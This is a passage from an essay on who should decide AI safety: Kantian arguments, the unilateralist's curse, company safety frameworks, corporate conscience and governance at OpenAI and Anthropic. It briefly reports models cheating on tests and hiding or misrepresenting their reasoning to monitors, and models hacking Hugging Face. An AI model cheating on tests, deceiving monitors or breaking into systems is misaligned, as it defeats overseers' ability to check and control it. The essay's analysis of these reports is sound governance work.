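Ripstein answers that the examples are of different kinds. Wills, public courts and patents depend on public institutions that give individuals these powers. Buying the stamp disappoints other collectors but places them under no new duty, because they already had to leave it alone when it belonged to the previous owner. This is a good answer about property, but it limits how Kant's argument applies to AI. A company that releases a model usually exposes strangers to a risk rather than placing them under a new duty, and people can disagree about whether the strangers' existing rights allow this. The argument about disputed judgement therefore fits AI better than the argument about one-sided acquisition.

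Under Simmons's anarchism, nobody owes the state obedience without consenting to it, but strangers do not owe a company deference either. A Lockean would add that people may defend their own rights when someone endangers them. A company that used this argument to escape regulation would therefore have to accept that outsiders could judge its conduct for themselves and act on their judgement.

Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, criticize Kant on his own terms. They argue that if nobody has real property rights before the state exists, those rights cannot create a duty to found one. They also take up the philosopher Billy Christmas's point that founding a state is itself one-sided, because some people set it up and impose it on the rest. In their view, both anarchy and the state let some people bind others, and the difference is one of degree.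 They admit that they have not proved anarchy superior and that the comparison depends partly on facts.

The point about founding a state has some force for AI. A regulator in Washington that cleared a model for release would also accept risks for people in Nairobi, who never authorized it to do so. That is a reason to go beyond national law, but not to leave the decision with the company, whose authority over those people is even weaker.

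### The unilateralist's curse

Kant's argument is about who has the right to decide. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use a separate argument, from probability, which shows that leaving the decision to each company can also produce worse results. They consider cases in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, and each has to estimate whether it would be harmful. In one of their examples, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

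When each member of a group can act alone, the group as a whole behaves like its most optimistic member. Everyone's estimate of the danger contains some error, so whoever acts is likely to have underestimated it. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that at least one of them will underestimate the danger enough to act.

Suppose that N careful companies each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and that one release is enough to cause the harm. Each company wrongly judges its model safe with probability p. A company gets it right with probability 1 − p, so if their errors are independent, all N get it right with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one releases is therefore:

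1 − (1 − p)^N

If six companies each have a 10% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. With twelve companies, it is 72%. To reduce the risk to 10% with six companies, each would have to cut its own error rate from 10% to about 1.7%.

Companies can lower the figure by pooling their judgements, even if no company's own judgement improves. The table shows the results under different rules when six companies assess the same model. It also includes an assumed 10% chance that each company wrongly judges a safe model dangerous, because a rule that blocks dangerous releases can also block safe ones.

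| Who must judge the model safe | Chance that a dangerous model goes out | Chance that a safe model stays back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the six | 47% | 0.0001% |
| At least two of the six | 11% | 0.006% |
| At least four of the six | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| All six | 0.0001% | 47% |
| One regulator with the same error rate | 10% | 10% |

Requiring everyone's agreement reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic company then decides. Requiring four votes keeps both kinds of error low. The last row is also relevant to the complaint that officials are no better than anyone else. A regulator that made mistakes as often as a company would still reduce the chance of a dangerous release from 47% to 10%, because only one judgement would count. But it would hold back far more safe models than six companies acting separately, and a vote among the companies would make fewer errors of both kinds than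 the regulator.

All of these figures except the regulator's hold only if AI companies make errors independently, and they probably don't. They use similar tests, hire from the same universities and read the same research. If all six always made the same errors, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% instead of 47%, and a vote would not reduce it.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a flaw in a common test misleads all six companies 5% of the time, and independent errors bring each company's total error rate to 10%. The chance that at least one releases is about 31%. Requiring four votes reduces it to about 5% but no further, because no vote among the six can correct a mistake they all share. Pooling judgements helps more when the people use different methods, which is a reason to include outside evaluators.

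The formula also leaves out whether a release can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers when trouble appears, but not one whose weights it has published, so the formula describes the second kind of release better. It also omits competitive pressure, which could make each company more inclined to believe that its own model is safe.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people in such a position should be less willing to act alone. If only one company thinks a certain ability is safe to release, it should take the others' doubts as evidence that it has made a mistake. They do not conclude that only a government can overcome the curse, and any company could adopt this principle now without a law. But to apply it, the company would have to know what the others had concluded about comparable models, and they would all have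 to mean roughly the same thing by "safe".

### Where companies draw the line

The companies' safety frameworks currently differ on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic and how much a model must contribute to it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It expressly does not adopt a legal definition, and Anthropic addresses the one in California's SB 53 in separate documents. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the question was whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out an attack with catastrophic results.

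Suppose a model helped someone carry out an attack that killed 500 people. That is ten times California's threshold of 50 casualties. OpenAI's framework sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, so the attack would fall short unless it also gravely injured many more people. It would be far short of a threat to humanity's existence. Under Meta's test, it would also matter whether the attacker could have managed without the model. If a rival's model offered the same help, the same people would have died, but Meta's model would not have been the unique cause.

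These definitions do not show that one company is more careful than another in practice. A company with a high bar for "catastrophic" may guard against smaller harms under its other policies, as Anthropic says it does. Companies may also apply similar safeguards to similar models despite the different wording. But the differences make their conclusions hard to compare, because two companies that both report no unacceptable risk may mean different things by it.

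A company that has chosen its definition must still decide whether a model meets it. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if progress in AI has doubled in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. This is more precise than most thresholds, but to apply it Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and separate the effect of automation from that of more staff and computing power. Two honest teams with the same data could reach different answers, as Ripstein's neighbours could about their boundary.

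The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons requires similar judgements. It concerns models that could substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists and so help a well-funded team develop a weapon with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Testing this directly would mean building the weapon, so Anthropic has to infer the answer from safer experiments and expert opinion. It then reports whether it believes its models' benefits to the world justify the risks, most of which fall on people outside the company.

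Anthropic acknowledges much of this. Its policy no longer specifies in advance which tests and safeguards each level of ability requires. Anthropic instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, and it warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. In the shorter run, it suggests that independent bodies such as auditors could enforce standards by voluntary means. But a company could refuse to submit to such a body or stop cooperating with it, and would then be left to judge its own safety argument.

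## The case for relying on each company's own conscience

The case for leaving safety decisions to the developer is mainly practical. On this view, a conscientious company will judge its models better and sooner than any official could, and its example will lead other companies to improve.

The claim that no law will keep AI safe if the people who build it do not care about safety is easily confused with the claim that, if they do care, nobody needs authority over them. Patients need conscientious surgeons, but few people conclude that surgeons need no licence. Relying on conscience alone would also require every company with a dangerous model to be conscientious, including companies that nobody has founded yet.

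### Knowledge and speed

A developer usually learns what a model can do before anyone else does, and can act the same day. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model widely but to limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. Legislators could hardly have written a rule for Astra before they knew what it could do.

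In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the gap in speed is growing more serious. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California's law came into force.

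But the developer may not know enough either. In a post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, even though inside knowledge should help most with dangers that outsiders have not thought of.

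A company's ability to act quickly also doesn't guarantee that it will. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in its report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the breach (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The developer's knowledge and speed are still a good reason to let it act first, but a weaker reason to make its decisions final. Similarly, an airline captain can divert a plane without asking anyone, and investigators can still examine the decision afterwards.

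### Leading by example

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes Anthropic's founding aim as a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this should work. A careful company publishes safety techniques that others adopt, and detailed risk analyses that help society oversee the whole industry. It also attracts good staff. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This can work even if the rivals aren't virtuous, as long as they want to hire the same people.

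AI companies have copied their rivals' safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic, and say that many modelled their frameworks on its policy. The contents overlap too. METR found safeguards on release in all twelve policies, protection of model weights in eleven and thresholds for dangerous abilities in nine.

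Governments probably prompted much of the later copying. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote during that summit, lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The early cases are better evidence that companies copy each other, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not have taken the idea from Anthropic alone, because METR had proposed it in 2023. A defender of the race could answer that governments asked for frameworks in Seoul because a few companies had shown that they could write them. This is plausible, but then the companies' example worked partly through governments.

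The copying was also slow and incomplete. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta's framework came 17 months after Anthropic's. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had still not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Stelling and colleagues' work can be used to measure how much companies could learn from each other. They scored the frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

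The gap was widest in governance, where the combined score was 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could borrow many governance practices from banks, which have long had risk officers and internal auditors, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. Even so, a strong race to the top should have closed more of this gap, because the better commitments were already public.

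Companies can copy weaker standards as well. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. If a competitor releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, these companies may lower their own. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

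Even a successful race leaves the slowest company as a problem. Take the six companies from the earlier calculation, each with a 10% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model. The chance that at least one does so is 47%. If five of them cut their error rate to 1% and the sixth changes nothing, the chance falls to:

1 − (0.99^5 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

That is a large improvement, and a good reason for a company to set an example. But the total cannot fall below the sixth company's 10%, however careful the other five become.

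Amodei does not claim that setting a good example is enough. He calls the race to the top a powerful way to counteract commercial pressure, but admits that it works better if the careful company is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In September 2026 he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. By November he was proposing legislation. The critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the danger of a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, his company has much to gain from being the one others follow.

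### Where coercion cannot reach

Laws work badly when the people subject to them only want to avoid punishment. Kant noticed this in Part Three of the *Religion* (6:95), where he wrote that every state may well wish its citizens were also virtuous, because a human judge cannot see into other people's minds, and virtue would do what is needed where the state cannot coerce people.

AI testing has many such places. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, a team has to try hard to get that help, with good prompts, suitable tools and enough time. A company that cares about the answer is more likely to make that effort. An inspector can confirm that the team ran the test but will find it harder to tell whether the team wanted to find anything. Thresholds make the problem worse. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had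 reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A statute with the same thresholds would create the same incentive.

This is the best argument that virtue is necessary, but it does not show that virtue is sufficient. Kant did not think it was, since he was describing what virtue could add to a state that already had courts and police. Legislators can also extend the law's reach by protecting employees who report a half-hearted test, or by giving outside testers enough access to repeat it. These measures matter most at companies that lack this virtue.

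### Whether institutions can carry the whole burden

A debate about economic justice raised a similar question. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls applied his principles of justice to society's main political and economic institutions, which he called its "basic structure", because they deeply affect people's prospects from birth. One principle allows inequality only if it benefits the worst off. He held that individuals have a duty to support just institutions, and to help create them where they are missing if doing so doesn't demand too much of them. As long as they follow just rules, they may largely pursue their own aims.

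G. A. Cohen objected to this division of labour in *Where the Action Is* (1997). Suppose a talented doctor will work longer hours only for much higher pay. Rawls's principle seems to allow the higher pay, because poorer patients benefit from the extra work. Cohen replied that the higher pay is necessary only because the doctor refuses to work the extra hours for less, and that someone who really believed in the principle would not bargain like this. He concluded that a just society needs an ethos, a shared sense of justice that guides people's choices within the rules. He added that if institutions matter because they deeply affect people's lives, personal choices and customs that no law prescribes can matter for the same reason.

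In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), Liam Murphy argued that the same basic principles apply to institutions and to people, and that institutions are a means by which people pursue justice together. On his view, people with bad institutions should not assume that their only duty is to reform them, since they may do more good by acting directly.

None of the three was writing about AI, but their disagreement bears on the common excuse that safety is the government's job. A company might use this excuse to justify releasing a model it believes to be dangerous, while obeying every existing law and publicly supporting a better one. On Murphy's argument, the excuse fails because the lack of a good law does not cancel the company's own reasons to prevent harm. On Rawls's view, the company still has a duty to help create just institutions, and it would fail in that duty if it lobbied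 against a law it knew to be necessary.

Andrew Williams argued against Cohen in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998) that principles of justice should be public rules, so that people can tell whether others are following them. He thought an ethos was too vague for that. It is hard to say how much extra pay the doctor may fairly ask for, and harder for a stranger to check. Cohen answered that people can share an ethos without precise rules, as the British did during the Second World War when they expected everyone to do their bit.

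Cohen's answer works for a widely shared attitude, which can survive some cheating. It works less well for AI companies, because one serious lapse may be enough to cause the harm. A company deciding whether to delay a release needs to know what its rivals are doing, and a general impression that they are doing their share is not enough. The debate therefore supports asking companies to do more than obey institutions, but neither Cohen nor Murphy proposed doing without institutions.

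### What companies owe where markets fail

In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), Joseph Heath explains why a business in particular might owe more than legal compliance. He argues that companies are justified in seeking profit because competition in a well-functioning market leads them to offer better products at lower prices. That justification does not cover profits that come from a market failure, such as passing costs on to outsiders or exploiting what customers do not know. Heath concludes that companies should not seek such profits even when the law allows them. Law is too imprecise, and enforcement too expensive, to correct every market failure, so ethics has to restrain companies where the law does not.

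Heath's view suits AI well, because a catastrophe would mostly harm outsiders, and customers know far less than the developer about a model's faults. It also sets a definite limit on companies, which may compete as hard as they like on quality and price but may not save money by leaving strangers exposed to a weapon that their model helped someone build. Companies may be less happy with another duty on Heath's list, which is not to oppose regulation that would correct a market failure.

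The economic theory of the second best poses a difficulty. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when a market fails to meet one condition for efficiency, meeting the others may not improve the result. Suppose a careful company withdraws a risky model and its customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. The careful company no longer puts outsiders at risk itself, but they may now be in more danger. So the right choice for a company depends partly on what its rivals will do, which it can't control and often can't observe.

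The duties Heath describes also require the company to estimate the harm it does to strangers, who take no part in the estimate. He presents ethics as a supplement to regulation, so a company that cited his theory as a reason to have no regulation would be misusing it.

### Trying out a rule before it becomes law

Good rules are hard to write for a technology that few people understand. Wildeford argues that promises help because companies can show that a practice works before legislators require it. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through industry associations before regulators built on them. Courts can also give promises legal force. Judges deciding whether a company was negligent often ask what similar companies do, so a precaution that most companies have adopted may become part of the reasonable care that all of them owe.

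Anthropic's policy shows the value of trying out safety rules before making them law. The company found that its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons were feasible, and it has used them since May 2025. This is useful evidence for legislators who are told that such safeguards would be impractical. The company also found that thresholds set in advance were much more ambiguous than it had expected. If a statute had copied the 2023 thresholds, officials would now have to enforce them even though the company itself could not tell exactly where they lay.

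Aviation is a weaker precedent for voluntary commitments than it appears, however. Congress began regulating air safety with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, when passenger flying was still a small business in the United States. Industry leaders had asked for the law and did not expect voluntary standards alone to win the public's trust.

The argument from negligence also has a weak point, because an industry's common practice may be inadequate. In the American case of *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, and few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution. Courts can therefore demand more than companies have volunteered, but in this case the ruling came only after the loss.

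Wildeford himself doubts that AI leaves enough time for the usual sequence, in which safety laws follow disasters. Pennsylvania, for example, passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911. A large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

A trial can also end with a law that changes too little. The laws in California and New York are enforced self-regulation. They leave companies to write and check their own frameworks, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The case for a trial is therefore strongest when someone outside the company judges the results and can require more than the company offered.

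### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Two companies showed restraint that no law required. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep banking and private messages secure online. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers.

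The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not announce a pause in the research. In their view, finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

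The secrecy seems to have been deliberate. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, one of which significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme called HAWK. Neither attack affected a system in use. The later findings concerned cryptography that was in use, and Anthropic withheld the details, giving up the scientific credit that publication would have brought. A defender of relying on conscience would predict this, and the companies acted on knowledge the public did not have.

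It is less clear how much of the restraint came from conscience. Both companies depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and they are hurrying to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027. Secrecy was therefore in their interest, and it was probably a much smaller sacrifice than stopping the research would have been.

The government was also closely involved. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the need for responsible conduct to the promises companies had made in the White House accord. Because the companies were under so many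 other pressures, we cannot tell from this case what they would have done alone.

The decision to continue the research has a good defence. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself, because cryptography grows stronger when people try to break it and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that.

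However, it counts against relying on each company's conscience. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third may find them too. VandeHei reports that Google had also told the government of faster progress than expected in this area, though to a lesser extent. The weaknesses will stay secret only if everyone who finds them keeps quiet, including anyone in a country whose government would rather use them.

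Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' account either. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but they have not published exactly when they found them. There are good security reasons for this, so an independent check would need someone with access to the secret material. Accounts of a pause also conflict. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear whether all of them did, while the NSA has pushed back on reports that it made such a request (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

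## What changes when the agent is a corporation

People who call an AI company conscientious may mean that its staff are, or that the company itself is. One can be true without the other, because staff leave, directors outvote one another, and a company may do something that few of its members wanted. Kant's account of virtue concerns individual people, so applying it to OpenAI or Anthropic requires some idea of what sort of agent a company is.

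### Reasons that belong to the company

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French argued that companies act for reasons of their own. Every company has what he called an internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who may decide what and who answers to whom, and rules, usually in the company's policies, for recognising which decisions count as the company's. For example, an engineer who puts a model's weights on a public website without permission has leaked them, but if the authorised executives had first approved the upload under the company's release policy, the company would have released the model.

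French's example was an oil company's decision to join a uranium cartel. The executives who voted for it might each have had private reasons, but the company's reason, such as making more money, was the one that fitted its policies.

A sceptic can reply that this is only a way of talking about what the executives did. Christian List and Philip Pettit offered a stronger argument in *Group Agency* (2011), based on a problem with voting. Suppose an AI company's three directors agree to hold back a new model if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and otherwise to release it. They vote as follows:

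| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The board's answers are inconsistent, even though each director's are consistent. The board has found by majority vote that the model is dangerous and the safeguards are inadequate, but has also voted to release the model.

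List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules have the same problem. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give each member equal weight, treat every question in the same way, and always produce complete and consistent answers to linked questions like these. A board has to give up one of these features. It could, for example, vote only on the two findings and let the decision follow from them. This board would hold the model back, although two of its three directors would personally release it. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its views consistent will sometimes hold views that most of its members reject. They therefore treat the group as an agent in its own right, although everything it does still depends on what its members do.

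The choice of procedure also affects safety. Suppose that a model is dangerous, its safeguards are inadequate, and each director has an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly. A board that votes on the findings will hold the model back about 80% of the time, while a board that votes only on release will do so about 70% of the time. Voting on the findings also causes a few more unnecessary delays. If the model is dangerous but its safeguards are adequate, the first board will wrongly hold it back 9% of the time and the second 7%.

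But a director can defeat the better procedure by lying. If Director B wants the model released, he can vote that it isn't dangerous. That flips the majority on that question, and the board releases the model. Even a well-designed board depends on its members' honesty.

List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can weigh the reasons on each side, and controls which option it takes. Blaming only individuals can leave nobody to answer for a serious harm. Pettit's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the later manslaughter prosecutions failed. An AI company's decision to release a model may involve as many people as that ferry's departure did.

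### Whether a company can have virtue

A company can be responsible for its acts without being virtuous. Kantian virtue is a person's struggle to resist his own inclinations because he recognises a duty. Matthew Altman argued in *The Decomposition of the Corporate Body* (2007) that a business cannot do this because it has no inclinations to resist and cannot reason. He argued that company policies, like laws, can encourage or discourage what employees do but can't determine the principles they act on, which Kant thought were the subject of moral judgement. Altman concluded that only the people in a business have Kantian duties.

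Norman Bowie had taken a more hopeful view in *Business Ethics: A Kantian Perspective* (1999). He described a firm as a moral community and asked what rules it would have if its members treated one another as Kant required. Managers would consider everyone a decision affects, and those people would have a say in the firm's rules. No group's interests would automatically come first, not even the shareholders'. Bowie also thought a firm has a limited duty to do good beyond its business.

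Much of this is compatible with Altman's argument. The people in a firm could have all the duties, including a duty to run the firm by Bowie's rules. The two disagree when Bowie gives duties to the firm itself. Altman reads Kant more accurately here, since nothing in a firm corresponds to the inner struggle. But outsiders depend on the company's conduct, and a company whose procedures reliably stop dangerous releases protects them whether or not it has a will.

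Bowie's rule about participation is harder for an AI company to follow than for most firms. A firm that runs a factory can consult its workers and neighbours, but a dangerous model might harm people anywhere, and no company could consult them all or say who speaks for them.

### What employees believe and what companies do

A company has no conscience of its own, so it has to rely on those of its members, and its decision structure determines whose count. In November 2026, the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described internal debates at the two companies, based on accounts from more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought researchers could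 solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

They worried partly about the evidence. Models learn by trial and error, earning rewards for passing tests, and they get better at cheating on those tests as they become more capable. Researchers also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

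Both companies replied. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe, and that the company might hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and the report gives no figure for how many employees share these fears. It concerns models that the companies had not released, so it does not show that either company released something its staff thought unsafe. It does show that some insiders wanted training to stop and that the companies continued it. In September, the head of Anthropic's alignment research had already written publicly that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

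This need not mean that executives are hypocrites, since they may believe that stopping would do more harm than good. But a stranger who meets several worried, sincere researchers from an AI company learns little about what the company will do, because those researchers don't make the decision. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy, staff comment on its risk reports, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, and any report about that officer must reach at least one board member. This helps an employee who has seen someone break the rules more than one who thinks the rules allow too much.

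The sociologist Ferreras (2025), in *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, would give staff much more power. She argues that they know about dangers sooner than any regulator could, and that rules made from outside will either stifle good research or reflect what the companies want. She proposes that workers elect a second chamber alongside the shareholders' board. The two chambers would choose the top managers together, and each could veto major decisions. Workers have less power than this even in Germany's large companies, where they elect half of the supervisory board but the investors' side has the deciding vote.

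Employees' knowledge is a good reason to listen to them, but their record on safety is mixed. When OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, apparently in part over safety, 700 of its 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and he returned. With a veto, the employees could have blocked the dismissal. A workers' chamber would also still leave out everyone who doesn't work at the company, and it would have some of the same financial interests as the investors' chamber, because many AI employees own shares in their companies.

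### Replacing a company's character

For Kant, only the person himself can reverse his ranking of duty and self-interest. A company's priorities, however, can change without anyone in it having a change of heart. A board can quickly adopt a better safety policy, and a later board can repeal it just as quickly. Replacing the company's leaders may also change its priorities.

OpenAI has rewritten its purpose several times. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 with the goal of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It dropped that phrase in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm to take a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Its new mission was to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, that was safe and benefited everyone. The 2025 version omits the word "safely". In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall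 Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said he did not think the omission made much difference, because state officials still require OpenAI's controlling foundation to focus on safety. He is probably right, but in that case the focus on safety depends on the state's requirement rather than the company's mission statement.

Anthropic's policy is somewhat harder to change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that chooses most of the directors. Anthropic must also publish each new version with a list of the differences. Until July 2026, the company had to share complete risk reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It made a small change because some of the material is too sensitive for everyone, and now it must share the complete reports with at least 200 employees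 and give other staff a version with a few omissions. That may well be sensible for security, but it reduces the number of employees who can compare the public report with the full one.

Being easy to change can also be an advantage. A person who discovers a bad habit may struggle with it for years, while a company can change its procedure or dismiss a reckless manager. But outsiders have no reason to think the company will be much the same next year.

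### Duties to investors

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors of an ordinary corporation must put shareholders first. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares how OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to loosen this duty. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people their company's conduct affects.

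Neither the statute nor the courts have specified how directors should strike that balance, so directors may sacrifice profit for safety but seldom have to. The people at risk can't enforce the balance, because under Delaware law directors of such a company owe no duty to members of the public based on their interest in the public benefit.

A company can state openly in its charter how it ranks duty and self-interest, whereas other people can't see how a person ranks them. Under OpenAI's charter, directors "must solely consider the Mission" on safety and security issues and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto the company's actions on these issues. The Foundation can also block any change to the company's public purpose.

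These protections came largely from outside the company. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to reduce the nonprofit to a large shareholder without control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose approval it needed, insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Fried and Reiter explain that the charter's priority for safety apparently came from the attorneys general too. They had this leverage because OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and they could not have demanded the same of a company that had always been an ordinary business.

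The structure's weak point is that it relies on the same few people. As of April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were meant to oversee. Fried told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board himself. If the directors let growth come first, hardly anyone but the attorneys general could intervene, and Fried and Reiter think those officials may lack the will, the means or the political influence to do so.

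### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed its own arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company's seven founders hold a separate special share, with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

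Public investors have the remaining votes but, as the company warned them in its filing, will generally be unable to change the outcome. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share carries no right to profits and that issuing more stock can't dilute it. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders.

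This protects Anthropic from impatient investors better than public benefit status alone, because a hedge fund can't buy enough shares to replace the leadership. But the protection depends on the founders' judgement, and each of them owned about 240 million shares at the time of the filing. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which reduces the financial temptation but doesn't remove it. The rule for disagreements is also awkward for safety, because a hard decision about whether to give up revenue might divide the founders, and the shareholders' votes would then count.

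The trustees' power is indirect. They choose directors and give advice, but the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). When Anthropic's leaders approve a risk report, they normally inform the Trust afterwards. The Trust must approve a report in advance only if the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks. It can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

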